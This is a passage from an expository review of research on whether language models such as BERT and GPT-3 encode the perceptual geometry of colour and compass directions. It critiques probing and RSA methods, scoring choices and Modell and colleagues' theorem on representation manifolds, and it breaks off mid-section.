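The embeddings were hidden states taken from every layer, with the colour words presented in three ways: alone, in sentences sampled at random from ordinary text, and in a shared set of sentences where only the colour changed, as in "the car is red" and "the car is green". The third method removes differences in context that could otherwise affect the embeddings, because in ordinary text "red" and "olive" appear in sentences about very different things.

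For comparison, the study included two simpler kinds of fixed word vector. One was fastText. The other came directly from co-occurrence statistics, in three versions. These vectors record, for each colour word, how much more often it appears near every other word than chance would predict. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(v, w) = log [P(v, w) / (P(v) × P(w))],

where P(v, w) is the probability of finding the words v and w together. It is zero if the two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts.

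### The match between similarity tables

For RSA, Abdou and colleagues compared the 153 pairwise similarities among the words' embeddings with those among the words' average colours. They made the colour similarities level off with distance, but this can't have affected the scores, because it preserves the order of the similarities and Kendall's tau depends only on that order.

The table gives tau for each embedding and the selectivity of a linear probe. The probe's score is the share of the variation in colour that it explained.

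| Embedding | Tau, best layer | Tau, mean over layers | Selectivity, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word alone | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| BERT, controlled sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, word alone | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, random sentences | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa, controlled sentences | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA, word alone | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
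| ELECTRA, random sentences | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, controlled sentences | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence, version with highest tau | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |

BERT's best layer reached a tau of 0.26 in random sentences and 0.24 in controlled ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.26 means that about 63% of pairs of similarities are in the same order for the embeddings as for the colours, compared with 50% by chance.

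BERT's hidden states and CIELAB agreed mostly on broad groups of colours. In both, the words nearest to "violet" included "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the furthest included "olive", "black" and "gray". Within such groups, the order of the similarities did not consistently match, so BERT did not reliably show which of two purples was closer to a third in CIELAB.

Even so, the match is probably real, because no embedding gave a significant correlation when the researchers shuffled the colours among the words. BERT's result also doesn't depend on choosing a favourable layer. In random sentences, the correlation averaged 0.20 across its layers, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

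RoBERTa's 0.33 for words presented alone is the highest tau in the study, but it is much less trustworthy. The model's layers averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so one high score could be luck, even though it was highly significant in the paper's test. Abdou and colleagues suspect that the models' training data never included a colour word by itself, which would explain why all three gave erratic results without a sentence.

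#### How little the larger models added

FastText scored 0.23, almost as high as BERT's best layer and higher than its average layer. RoBERTa did worse than fastText in both kinds of sentence, even at its best layer. Comparing best layers favours the larger models, because fastText has no layers to choose from. Of the three sets of co-occurrence vectors, only the best, at 0.17, scored significantly above zero. The other two scored 0.14 and 0.11.

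BERT and fastText differed only slightly, whereas BERT should have done clearly better if contextual processing were responsible for the colour geometry. Much of the match with perceptual colour space was already present in systems that learn which words tend to occur near each other. The most likely source of the match is therefore the text itself, where words for similar colours appear in similar contexts. This fits Williams's suggestion that a model's match with colour space may arise as a side effect, because the statistics of colour words mirror that space. BERT may still have a richer structure that this test was too coarse to detect, but the experiment gives no evidence of one.

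In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major differences between the text-only models and two models trained on both text and visual data, VisualBERT and VideoBERT. Any improvement in the geometry from visual training was too small to detect with 18 colour words.

#### Larger versions of BERT

Abdou and colleagues also used the controlled sentences to test four smaller versions of BERT, which have about 11 million to 110 million adjustable weights.

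| Model | Tau, best layer | Tau, mean over layers | Selectivity, best layer | Selectivity, mean over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 0.077 | 0.043 | 0.729 | 0.582 |
| BERT-small | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.734 | 0.598 |
| BERT-medium | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.739 | 0.654 |
| BERT-base | 0.162 | 0.092 | 0.740 | 0.677 |

They concluded that as models grow, alignment rises progressively and the geometry of colour words moves towards isomorphism with CIELAB. The overall trend in tau is upward, especially if we include the 0.24 of the larger BERT in the main experiment. But BERT-medium scored below BERT-small, and the best selectivity barely changed. None of the four smaller models beat the 0.17 of the best co-occurrence vectors, let alone fastText, so in this range greater size helped BERT catch up with much simpler methods. Talk of isomorphism also seems premature, because even the largest BERT's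 ordering differed from CIELAB's on more than a third of the comparisons.

### Why the probe scored well on every embedding

The probe results look much stronger than the RSA results, with selectivity reaching 0.78. Abdou and colleagues concluded that the probes were extracting information from the colour words' embeddings instead of memorising, but the design of their test makes this conclusion doubtful.

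A probe needs more than 18 examples, so the researchers used the 330 chips. Because a chip has no embedding of its own, they gave each one a weighted average of the embeddings of the words people had used for it. If 34 speakers called a chip "green" and 17 called it "turquoise", its vector would be two thirds of the vector for "green" plus one third of the vector for "turquoise". Two chips that everyone called "green" would have identical vectors, even if one was much darker.

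Abdou and colleagues then divided the data into six parts, trained the probe on five and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. Their method section doesn't mention keeping chips with the same name together, so a held-out green chip would usually have near-copies among the training chips. The probe could predict its colour just by learning the average colour of the chips called "green", so the test doesn't measure how well the probe handles colour words it wasn't trained on.

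A little algebra shows how serious the problem is. Let E be the table of embeddings, with one row for each of the 18 words, and let M be the table of naming proportions, with one row for each of the 330 chips. The chip vectors are then ME, and a probe with weights W predicts the colours

(ME)W = M(EW).

The product EW has 18 rows and three columns, so it assigns each word a point in CIELAB. The probe predicts a chip's colour by averaging these points, weighted by how often people used each word for that chip. If the 18 embeddings are linearly independent, as 18 vectors with hundreds of numbers each almost always are, a suitable W can assign any 18 points to the words. An unrestricted probe could therefore fit the chips equally well from any such embeddings, including random ones. Its success would depend on how well human naming predicts colour, not on the language model.

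The study's probe penalised large weights, so some embeddings could make the task easier than others. This may explain why selectivity ranged from 0.70 for the weakest co-occurrence vectors to 0.78 for ELECTRA. Even with the penalty, selectivity doesn't measure colour geometry. When BERT read the colour words alone, its layers had an average tau of 0.01, which is no match at all, but an average selectivity of 0.73. The natural baseline would be a random vector for each word, and judging from the algebra, it would probably score almost as well as the models.

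The shuffled control doesn't detect the problem. Abdou and colleagues shuffled colours among the chips, so two chips that everyone called "green" could get unrelated colours, and no probe could predict them from their names. Hewitt and Liang attached random labels to words. The equivalent here would assign each word a random colour and give each chip the mixture of its words' colours. A flexible enough probe could learn this control perfectly, because the target would be an exact linear function of the chip vectors, and selectivity would then fall to zero or below.

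Abdou and colleagues also ranked the individual numbers in the embeddings by how heavily the probe relied on them. About ten explained roughly 40% of the variation in colour, and 30 to 40 explained about 70%, nearly as much as the full embeddings. This doesn't establish that the model has a compact "colour subspace", because the embeddings are mixtures of 18 vectors and so span at most 17 independent directions, whatever the vectors stand for. The 30 to 40 numbers show how widely the probe spread its weights, not how many directions the model uses to represent colour.

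A fairer test would fit the probe on 17 words and predict the colour of the eighteenth. With so few training words, the test would be hard to pass and a failure would be hard to interpret. Adding more colour words would help more than adding more colour chips.

RSA doesn't have this problem, because it uses one vector and one average colour for each word. The main evidence for a correspondence in these models therefore comes from RSA.

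### Warm and cool colours

The models' representations of warm colours, such as red, orange and yellow, matched CIELAB better on average than those of blues and greens. Abdou and colleagues first noticed this in the scores for single words and chips. They then divided the chips into warm and cool, and the probe explained more of the variation among the warm chips for every model and type of sentence.

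They linked the difference to work on how efficiently people communicate about colour. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, imagined a speaker who names a chip and a listener who has to guess which chip it is. The listener's average surprisal for chip c is

S(c) = Σ P(w | c) × log₂ [1 / P(c | w)],

where the sum runs over the words w that people use for the chip. If everyone uses one word for the same 8 chips and no others, each of those chips has a surprisal of 3 bits. If the word covers 64 chips, the figure is 6 bits. Across 110 languages, warm colours had lower surprisal than cool ones. Gibson and colleagues also analysed a large collection of photographs and found that objects tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool-coloured. They proposed that people have more need to talk precisely about warm colours because objects are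 what they usually talk about.

Abdou and colleagues conjectured that this bias affects how people use colour words in writing, and that models learn it from that text. In support, they found that the probe did worse on chips with higher surprisal. The correlations were significant but weak, between 0.12 and 0.17.

The link to communicative need is not secure, however. In *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues built an artificial naming system for each language by sorting 80 colour chips into as many groups as the language had colour terms, using CIELAB distance alone. Communicative need played no part in this grouping, but warm colours still tended to have lower surprisal. When the researchers weighted the chips by how often their colours appeared in foreground objects, average surprisal in the artificial systems correlated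 at 0.73 with that in the real languages. So the uneven shape of colour space may explain much of the warm–cool difference. In a separate analysis, they did find signs that communicative need shapes colour naming beyond what perception predicts.

The probe's results have a simpler explanation. According to figures cited in *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on colour and emotion, "green" and "blue" together cover about half of colour space, and warm categories are smaller. The probe has to give the same answer for every chip that people call only "green", however much the chips differ. It will therefore make larger errors on broad categories than on narrow ones, even with perfect embeddings. This would also produce the correlation with surprisal, since surprisal is higher for words that cover many chips. Abdou and colleagues report that the probe's worst predictions clustered among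 the greens and blues.

This objection doesn't apply to the RSA scores for single words, which were also higher on average for warm colours. But "violet" and "purple", neither a typical warm colour, were among the best-aligned words. There were only 18 words, so one or two could easily change the averages.

### Fixed phrases and syntactic variety

If the geometry comes from text, how people use a colour word should affect how well its embedding matches its colour. Abdou and colleagues tested this by predicting each word's RSA score from statistics about its use in a large collection of web text, starting with its frequency.

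They report that words in more fixed phrases had lower scores. This makes sense, because the "Red" in "Red Army" and the "Black" in "Black Death" do little to describe how anything looks. However, their measure of fixed phrasing is an entropy, which is low when a word keeps appearing with the same few neighbouring words, and they report a negative coefficient for it. Taken literally, this would mean that words in fixed phrases scored higher. Perhaps they reversed the sign of the measure before fitting the model, but the paper's description leaves the direction of the effect uncertain.

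The findings about syntax are clearer. Scores were higher for words that appeared in a wider variety of grammatical roles, that modified a wider variety of other words, and that more often directly modified a noun, as in "a green door". A word that describes many different things gives a model more chances to separate the colour from the objects that have it.

Colour words that appeared more often in statements like "the banana is yellow" did not match CIELAB any better. Some researchers had suggested that such assertions could indirectly connect words with the world. The result may be because people seldom state the usual colour of a thing, but the study did not test this.

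These correlations are based on 18 words. Testing more models doesn't add much independent evidence, because largely the same words scored well or badly in each model. A word's frequency, its range of uses and the size of its colour category are also likely to be related, so it is difficult to tell which of them matters.

### Nearly a million colour names

The 18 words are an easy selection because they are common and describe colours directly. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, repeated the comparison with 953,522 colours and names from a website where anyone can name a colour. The names had at most five words and included "mustard taxi yellow" and "mathematically perfect purple". Each name had its own embedding, so the probe could no longer rely on mixtures of the same 18 vectors.

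The researchers used large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, a model that also learned by filling in missing text. Alignment was low overall and fell further as the names became more subjective. FastText again did well against the larger models. For BERT, the probe averaged 0.401 on names containing a colour word and 0.381 on names without one. These scores are a more realistic measure of how well a linear probe can predict colour from a description, but they aren't directly comparable with the 2021 selectivities because the names are much more varied.

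Among names for yellows, the probe also did better within a single theme than across themes. It scored 0.811 on names about the sun, 0.737 on names about bananas and 0.529 on names about taxis, but only 0.453 on all three groups together. Names within a group share a word or theme, so the differences between their embeddings come mainly from the other words. Embeddings from different groups also differ in ways unrelated to colour, such as the difference between a taxi and a banana.

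A second experiment asked the models to complete a comparison between two colour names, such as "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper", after seeing several completed examples. The models often ranked the right word ("darker" in this case) at or near the top of 81 possible comparatives, and did about as well on subjective names as on plain ones. Loyola and colleagues took this to mean that the models had learned relations among colours from language but couldn't translate them into positions in colour space. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because a model that simply favoured common comparatives could also do well if most of the correct answers were common.

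The advantage of basic colour terms is much larger in newer models, though it was measured differently. Loyola and colleagues found in 2026 that peak alignment with CIELAB was three to four times as high for descriptions containing a basic colour term, such as "bright red", as for those without one, such as "dull teal". Eleven of the 18 words in the 2021 experiment were basic terms, so its scores probably overstate how well the models it tested captured colour language in general.

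## Colours and directions taught to GPT-3 from a few examples

Loyola and colleagues doubted in 2023 that models could translate the relations they learn among colours into positions in colour space. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) had already tested whether text-only models can do this when given some of the positions as examples. The largest model they tested was GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion adjustable weights that is now far behind current models.

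The researchers put examples in a prompt, asked GPT-3 for the next label and scored its answer. They did not measure distances between GPT-3's embeddings at any layer, so any conclusion about geometry is an inference from the answers. That inference could be wrong, because GPT-3 could have learned from text that north is the opposite of south without placing the two words opposite each other in any space.

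### What the prompts contained

For directions, each example was a grid of zeros with a single 1, followed by a name for the position of the 1:

```
World:
[0. 0. 1.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer: northeast
```

The grids had between one and eight rows and columns. Patel and Pavlick left out ambiguous grids, such as those with the 1 in the exact centre. They used similar grids for the spatial words left, right, up, down, top and bottom.

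For colours, each example was an RGB code and a name:

```
RGB: (255, 0, 0)
Answer: red
```

The 367 colour names included "cyan", "forest green" and "deep tuscan red". Each direction prompt contained about 20 examples and each colour prompt more than 60, followed by a new grid or colour code with the answer left blank. The model's weights stayed fixed, so anything it learned about the task came from the prompt.

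The main test used words missing from the examples. For directions, the examples came from one part of the compass, such as north, northeast and east, and the test used other directions, such as south, southwest and west. Someone who knows how directions relate can work these out, since two well-chosen points on the compass determine all the others.

Every colour prompt included the three primary and three secondary colours. Another 57 examples came from the region around one of those six, such as shades of red, and the test used the remaining colours. Each region extended 150 units from its central colour, so it covered about a tenth of the RGB cube. Patel and Pavlick averaged the results over the six regions.

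### Original, rotated and random worlds

GPT-3's training data came from the web, which has many tables pairing colour names with RGB codes, so a model could name a code correctly just by remembering the pair. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick ran every test in three kinds of world.

The original world uses the true labels, while a rotated world moves all the labels together. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods with someone who points east and says it is north. You would then take west to be south, because you know that south is opposite north. In the matching grid, the right edge is "north", the bottom "east", the left edge "south" and the top "west", so the top right corner is "northwest". They used turns of 90°, 180° and 270° and averaged the scores. These are three of the relabellings that preserve every distance on the compass ring.

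They rotated the colours around an axis in RGB space. For example, a 90° turn around a line through the middle of the RGB cube, parallel to its blue axis, changes the code (r, g, b) to (255 − g, r, b). The name "red" moves from (255, 0, 0) to (255, 255, 0), which is normally yellow, and "dark red" moves from (139, 0, 0) to (255, 139, 0), which is normally an orange. The two codes are 116 units apart before and after the turn.

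In a random world, the names are shuffled, so knowing which code is "red" gives no clue to which is "dark red".

A model that relies on memorised pairs should do well in the original world and badly in the rotated and random ones. A model that relies on relations among the words should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds, because rotation preserves those relations, but fail in the random ones. The random worlds also show how high a model can score when the relations don't help.

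### GPT-3's scores on words missing from the prompt

Top-1 accuracy counts only a model's most probable answer, while top-3 accuracy counts an item as correct if any of its three most probable answers is right. These are GPT-3's results:

| Missing words | Measure | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | Top-1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Directions | Top-3 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
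| Colours | Top-1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Colours | Top-3 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The pattern is the one that relational knowledge predicts. Rotation barely affected the scores, while shuffling lowered them sharply.

Patel and Pavlick give a chance level of 0.13 for directions (one in eight) and 0.00 for colours (one in 367, rounded down). They use the same figures for top-3 accuracy, but these are too low. Three different random guesses among eight directions would include the right one 0.375 of the time, so GPT-3's top-3 accuracy of 0.60 is closer to chance than it seems.

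GPT-2, an earlier model, failed in all four sizes tested. In the original worlds its top-1 scores were between 0.10 and 0.13 for directions and between 0.06 and 0.11 for colours. Its largest version had less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3, and Patel and Pavlick tested nothing in between, so their study can't show at what size the ability appears. BERT also failed, reaching only 0.10 on colours in the original world even after further training on 67 examples. Its hidden states had shown some colour geometry in the 2021 experiment, so a model can have some of the geometry without being able to do this task.

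#### The figure of "over 40%"

The paper's text reports over 40% top-1 accuracy for GPT-3 on colours, but the main table gives 0.23. The higher figure matches results in the appendix from another version of the test, whose prompt contained the six primary and secondary colours plus 64 others chosen at random from the whole set. In that version, GPT-3 scored 0.42 in the original world, 0.41 in rotated worlds and 0.14 in the random one. Random selection makes the task easier because a missing colour is more likely to have a close neighbour in the prompt. The 0.23 comes from the harder version, where most examples came from a single region.

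#### How far off the wrong answers were

For a dark red, "wine" is a better answer than "cyan", but accuracy counts both as equally wrong. Patel and Pavlick therefore also measured the RGB distance between the colour the model named and the correct one. GPT-3's average distance was 96.3, compared with 174.9 for colour words picked at random. The smallest GPT-2 averaged 328.3, mainly because the researchers counted any answer that wasn't a colour as 500 units off.

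They report that 53% of the smallest model's answers were words of the right kind, compared with 98% for GPT-3. If these percentages hold for colours, the penalty accounts for 235 of the smallest model's 328.3 units. When the smallest model did name a colour, it was off by about 176 units on average, no better than a random colour word. GPT-3's colour answers were off by about 88 units, so they did contain information about the code.

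#### Failure on compound directions

GPT-3 did badly when the examples covered only north, south, east and west and the test used the four directions between them. It scored 0.12 in the original world, 0.11 in rotated worlds and 0.10 in the random one. A model that could add north and east to get northeast should have done better, but GPT-3 may have treated the four labels in the prompt as the only permitted answers. In that case, the low scores would be weak evidence about what it had learned about "northeast" from text.

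### Yetman's argument against a lookup table

Yetman uses the colour results to argue that language models sometimes rely on representations rather than acting as lookup tables, which store inputs alongside the matching outputs. Unlike a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, a system that can multiply can also work out 13 × 12.

A lookup table learned from the web might contain the true pairs of codes and colour names, but probably not the rotated ones. But GPT-3's top-3 accuracy was about the same in both worlds, at 0.34 and 0.36. Yetman concludes that a lookup table can hardly explain this, and that the natural alternative is a learned representation of the structure of colour space. GPT-3 could use such a representation to infer a new colour name's position from the positions of others. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also treats the rotated worlds as a control for memorised pairs.

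One objection is that a model could retrieve answers approximately, by grouping similar inputs and giving the inputs in each group similar outputs. A crude translation program, for example, might translate "kitty" as *chaton* because it is spelled like "kitten". Yetman replies that such groups would themselves be learned representations of features of the input, so the objection only describes how a representation might work.

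Yetman also accepts that behaviour can't settle the matter. A driver who collects her children from school on the way home may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. He therefore recommends examining a model's internal states. He uses the rotated worlds to argue that a lookup table is implausible. The strength of that argument depends on whether anything else could produce the same scores.

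### Repeating the nearest label

A very simple program with no information about colour words could produce much of the colour pattern by always repeating the label of the numerically closest code in the prompt. "Blue" is in every prompt, so the program would often output "blue" when given the code for "dark blue".

Patel and Pavlick's main scoring method accepts that answer because it counts part of the correct name as a match. For "deep tuscan red", both "tuscan red" and "red" are right, but "deep red" is wrong. This raises the program's score considerably, because many of the 367 names add a modifier to a more basic name, such as "dark" (in 43 names) or "light" (in 24).

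The program would do just as well in rotated worlds, because rotation preserves the distances between codes. It would do badly in random worlds, where the nearest code has an unrelated name. So it would produce the same pattern as relational knowledge without any knowledge of how colours relate. Patel and Pavlick similarly acknowledge that a coarse sense of numerical closeness may be enough to tell their colours apart.

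This explanation is more plausible because the prompt always included the same six colours, red and blue among them. GPT-3 therefore never had to work out where blue was from the position of red, as you have to work out where south is from north in the example of the woods. Pavlick's later review, *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), gives the example of GPT-3 naming navy after seeing mostly reds and pinks, but "blue" was in that prompt too.

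The program's wrong answers would also have fairly small errors. GPT-3's average error of 96.3 should therefore be compared with the error from repeating the nearest label, as well as the error from random colour words.

If GPT-3 worked like this, Yetman would still be right that it wasn't retrieving memorised pairs. He could also say that it represented how close the numbers in the prompt were to one another, but that would not be a representation of colour space learned from the use of colour words.

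#### What remains under exact scoring

The appendix also reports scores that count only the exact name as correct. The table compares GPT-3's top-1 accuracy under both methods for the original, rotated and random worlds, in that order.

| Test | Partial names accepted | Exact names only |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, examples from one region | 0.23, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.08 |
| Colours, random examples | 0.42, 0.41, 0.14 | 0.19, 0.18, 0.08 |
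| Directions | 0.30, 0.29, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.05 |
| Spatial words | 0.28, 0.27, 0.13 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.04 |

GPT-3's accuracy on colour names missing from the prompt is about 18% in rotated worlds, less than half the "over 40%" for colours. The lower figure is better evidence of relational knowledge, because GPT-3 can't find these names by repeating the prompt. It may arrive at "dark blue", for example, because the new code differs from that of "blue" roughly as "dark red" differs from "red". A random choice among the roughly 300 missing names would be right about 0.3% of the time.

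GPT-3's exact score of 0.08 in the random worlds casts doubt on these figures, because no strategy could name more than about one in 300 missing colours on average in a properly shuffled world. Either the random worlds kept some true pairs, or some test colours were also in the prompt, or the reported scores are wrong. The appendix contains at least one error, since it gives the smallest GPT-2 a perfect exact score on colours in the random world, even though it scored only 0.03 when partial names were also accepted. GPT-3's lead in rotated worlds, 0.20 against 0.08, may well be real, but a problem that raised the random score could also have raised the others.

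#### Whether the compass scores beat chance

With colour names, GPT-3 has little to infer about where the main hues are. The compass is a better test in this respect, because a prompt with only north, northeast and east doesn't show where south or west is. However, GPT-3's scores on the compass test may be no better than chance.

If the scoring method accepts "north" for "northeast", a random guess is right one time in eight for a simple direction and three times in eight for a compound one. That averages 0.25, close to GPT-3's 0.30. Repeating the nearest label from the prompt could score higher. Suppose the prompt has north, northeast and east, and the test covers the other five directions. The nearest label is "north" for northwest and "east" for southeast, and the scoring would accept both, for a score of 0.40 in the original world and every rotated one. This strategy would score zero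 if the test covered only south, southwest and west.

Patel and Pavlick may not have accepted partial names, such as "north" for "northeast", in every test. When the prompt had only the four simple directions, GPT-3 scored 0.12 on the compound ones. If partial names had counted, picking one of the four simple directions at random would have scored 0.50.

Exact scoring puts GPT-3 below the chance level of one in eight, but it may be too strict. It reduced accuracy on the spatial words about as much as on the directions, although none of the six spatial words is part of another. It must therefore have rejected some answers for another reason, perhaps because GPT-3 continued writing after giving the right word.

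An easier test gives firmer evidence that GPT-3 could at least learn the layout of the grids. The test's 20 examples covered all eight directions, and only the final grid was new. GPT-3 scored 0.43 in the original world, 0.46 in rotated worlds and 0.18 in the random one. Exact scoring lowered these scores only to 0.38, 0.39 and 0.14.

Patel and Pavlick say they randomly assigned names to points in the random world. This could mean two things, and how much GPT-3's failure there reveals about relations depends on which they did. If each position kept the same wrong label throughout, GPT-3 could have learned the labels from the examples, as it could in a rotated world, so its failure would suggest that it was relying on the usual relations among directions. If each grid got its own random label, there was no rule to learn and any model would have failed.

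#### The claim of near-isomorphism

Patel and Pavlick suggest that the conceptual space a model learns from text might be nearly isomorphic to one learned from interacting with the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says the colour results suggest a geometry nearly isomorphic to RGB space, though it describes the task in reverse, with GPT-3 producing colour codes from names. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Patel and Pavlick's study as an indication that the structure learned from text is isomorphic to that of the domain.

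The scores are far too low to support such a strong claim. A model could get one exact colour name in five with a much weaker correspondence, for example by placing most names in the right family of hues and distinguishing some darker shades from lighter ones. Even a model that matched RGB perfectly would not match colour as people see it. Pavlick's later description of GPT-3's performance as "significantly above chance (albeit far from perfectly)" is more measured, though it is uncertain whether GPT-3 performed above chance on directions.

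### Related tests on later models

No one appears to have repeated the rotated-world and random-world experiments with newer models, but some later experiments test parts of the explanation. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the RGB values of the 330 Munsell chips and asked for English colour names. Many did poorly, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model named the chips much as English speakers do.

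All 39 models struggled when the same colours appeared as CIELAB coordinates, which suggests that they relied on knowing how RGB codes work. GPT-3 had much less of this knowledge. Given an RGB code and no examples, it produced the right name only 7.3% of the time. A newer model would probably do better in the original world than in a rotated one, and the gap would give some idea of how much of its performance came from memorised pairs.

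Imel and Zaslavsky also replaced the colour words with invented labels. They gave four of the models labelled RGB values, described the numbers only as "features", and asked the models to label all 330 chips. Some of those answers became the examples for the next round. Over several rounds, labels that began at random came to cover regions resembling human colour categories. The invented labels had no prior use in text, so the structure must have come from the numbers. This makes it more plausible that GPT-3 could do well by comparing RGB codes.

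But numerical closeness alone may not be enough. When the researchers described circles to Gemini by two numbers, the radius and the angle of a line inside the circle, it struggled to sort them into categories, and they had to use pictures instead. They suggest that colours were easier because text online often describes them with numbers. Gemini may have recognised the RGB values as colours even though the prompt never mentioned colour.

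*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested whether models could use compass directions in rotated coordinate systems, not whether they could learn them from examples. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) reports fragile performance in a small model whose training left out one of the eight answers.

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) asked models to continue patterns that linked words to symbols. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. To find out how much the words contributed, they also tested the symbols alone and replaced the words with unrelated ones such as "banana" and "fireplace". The best models matched people in several conditions but were more sensitive to the order of the examples. Researchers could add a similar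 control to Patel and Pavlick's colour task by replacing the colour names with invented words and asking GPT-3 for the label of the closest example. Scoring the answers as if the real names were still there would show how much of GPT-3's accuracy came from comparing numbers.

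## The loop of hues, and why text statistics produce it

Patel and Pavlick could examine only GPT-3's answers, but Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the embeddings of colour names. They found that the embeddings lie roughly along a closed loop, in the order of the hues on a colour wheel. They also worked out the conditions under which distances along such a loop match distances in the domain it represents. A year later, other researchers explained similar loops, such as a circle of months, by how often words appear near each other in text. The same explanation may hold for hues, but they didn't test colour words.

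### Colour names in a text-embedding model

The colour names came from a survey by the webcomic XKCD, in which people named colours shown on their screens. Each name has a hex code, a six-character way of writing an RGB value. Modell and colleagues put every name into the same two sentences, one stating the colour of an object and the other asking what colour it is. They embedded this text with an OpenAI model that outputs 3,072 numbers per text, scaled so that every embedding has length 1.

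Modell and colleagues drew the embeddings in three dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The colours formed a rough, bent loop from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. They call such a curve or surface a representation manifold. They point out that the model could have arranged colours by wavelength or by RGB value instead. A wavelength scale would have produced a line rather than a loop.

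Before plotting, they removed names with saturation (distance from grey) below 0.4 or brightness above 0.8, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour (such as fruits and gemstones), and some further outliers. Colour has three dimensions, and this filter removed much of the variation in two of them, saturation and brightness. If the embeddings follow colour closely, the remaining names should form a loop, but the plot can't show how prominent hue would be among all colour names. If the researchers identified the outliers by looking at the embeddings, removing them would also have made the loop look tidier.

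#### Names that contain two hues

Many names in the XKCD survey combine two neighbouring hues, such as "blue green", "yellowish orange" and "reddish purple". These names could produce a loop by themselves. Suppose a model's embeddings of "red", "orange", "yellow", "green", "blue" and "purple" are all at right angles to one another, so they contain no information about which hues are similar. Suppose the model also places one compound name for each neighbouring pair halfway between its two parts. The six compounds then link the six basic words into a ring, and the first two principal components of the twelve points show a loop in hue order.

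Compound colour names such as "reddish purple" cause the same spelling problem as "northeast" does for the compass. A loop produced by shared words would still reflect something about human vision, because people say "reddish purple" but hardly ever "reddish green". However, the model could produce that loop without learning from context that purple looks more like red than green does. Repeating the experiment with single-word names would show how much of the loop depends on compounds.

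### When lengths along a loop match lengths on the hue circle

Modell and colleagues treat a property, such as hue, as a set of values with a distance between any two. For hue, the values are angles on a circle, and the distance d between two hues is the length of the shorter arc between them. Let φ(z) be the part of an embedding that depends on the hue z, scaled to length 1.

Their first hypothesis is that φ is continuous and one-to-one, so that similar hues have similar embeddings and no two hues share one. If so, a circle of values produces a closed loop of embeddings, and a line of values produces a curve with two ends. The hypothesis does not determine how the loop bends or how evenly the hues are spaced along it.

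They add a second hypothesis about nearby hues: their cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them, and falls as that distance grows. In symbols,

φ(z) · φ(z′) = g(d²),

where g is a smooth function whose slope at zero, g′(0), is negative. The function can be different for different properties, and nobody has to know what it is.

The theorem follows in a few steps. For two embeddings of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is

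‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 1 + 1 − 2φ(z) · φ(z′) = 2 − 2g(d²).

Every embedding has a similarity of 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1. For small d, we can therefore replace g(d²) with 1 + g′(0)d². The constants cancel, which leaves

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Taking square roots, the distance between two nearby embeddings is about √(−2g′(0)) times the distance between their hues. To measure a longer stretch of the loop, we cut it into n equal steps and add up their lengths. The error in each step is at most proportional to the square of the step's length, so it shrinks like 1/n², and the total error over n steps shrinks like 1/n. With ever smaller steps, the error disappears and

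length along the loop = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the hue circle.

The constant is the same all the way round because g is the same everywhere.

The match applies to lengths along the loop and not to straight lines across it. Here is an invented example. Let the hue at angle θ have the embedding

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) / √2.

Hues a quarter-turn apart have a cosine similarity of −0.5 and a straight-line distance of 1.73. Opposite hues have a similarity of 0 and a distance of only 1.41, so in a straight line red is closer to its opposite than to a hue a quarter-turn away. The loop's length per radian, √(−2g′(0)), is 1.58, so a quarter-turn along the loop measures 2.48 and a half-turn 4.97, exactly twice as far. This loop satisfies both hypotheses perfectly, but it would get a poor score from RSA with straight-line or cosine distances.

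Modell and colleagues suggest why a network might bend a loop like this. Each layer of a network relies heavily on linear functions of its input. On a flat circle, a linear function can rise and fall only once per turn, which is enough to separate reds from greens but not to pick out a narrow band of greens. Extra dimensions such as cos 2θ and sin 2θ allow narrower peaks. This advantage is plausible, but the theorem doesn't depend on it, and neither the theorem nor the plots show that a model uses lengths along the loop.

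### How well the colour loop fits

To estimate lengths along the loop, Modell and colleagues linked each embedding to its K nearest neighbours, using the smallest K that joined all the points into one network. They then found the shortest route through the network between each pair of colours and compared its length with the pair's distance on the hue circle.

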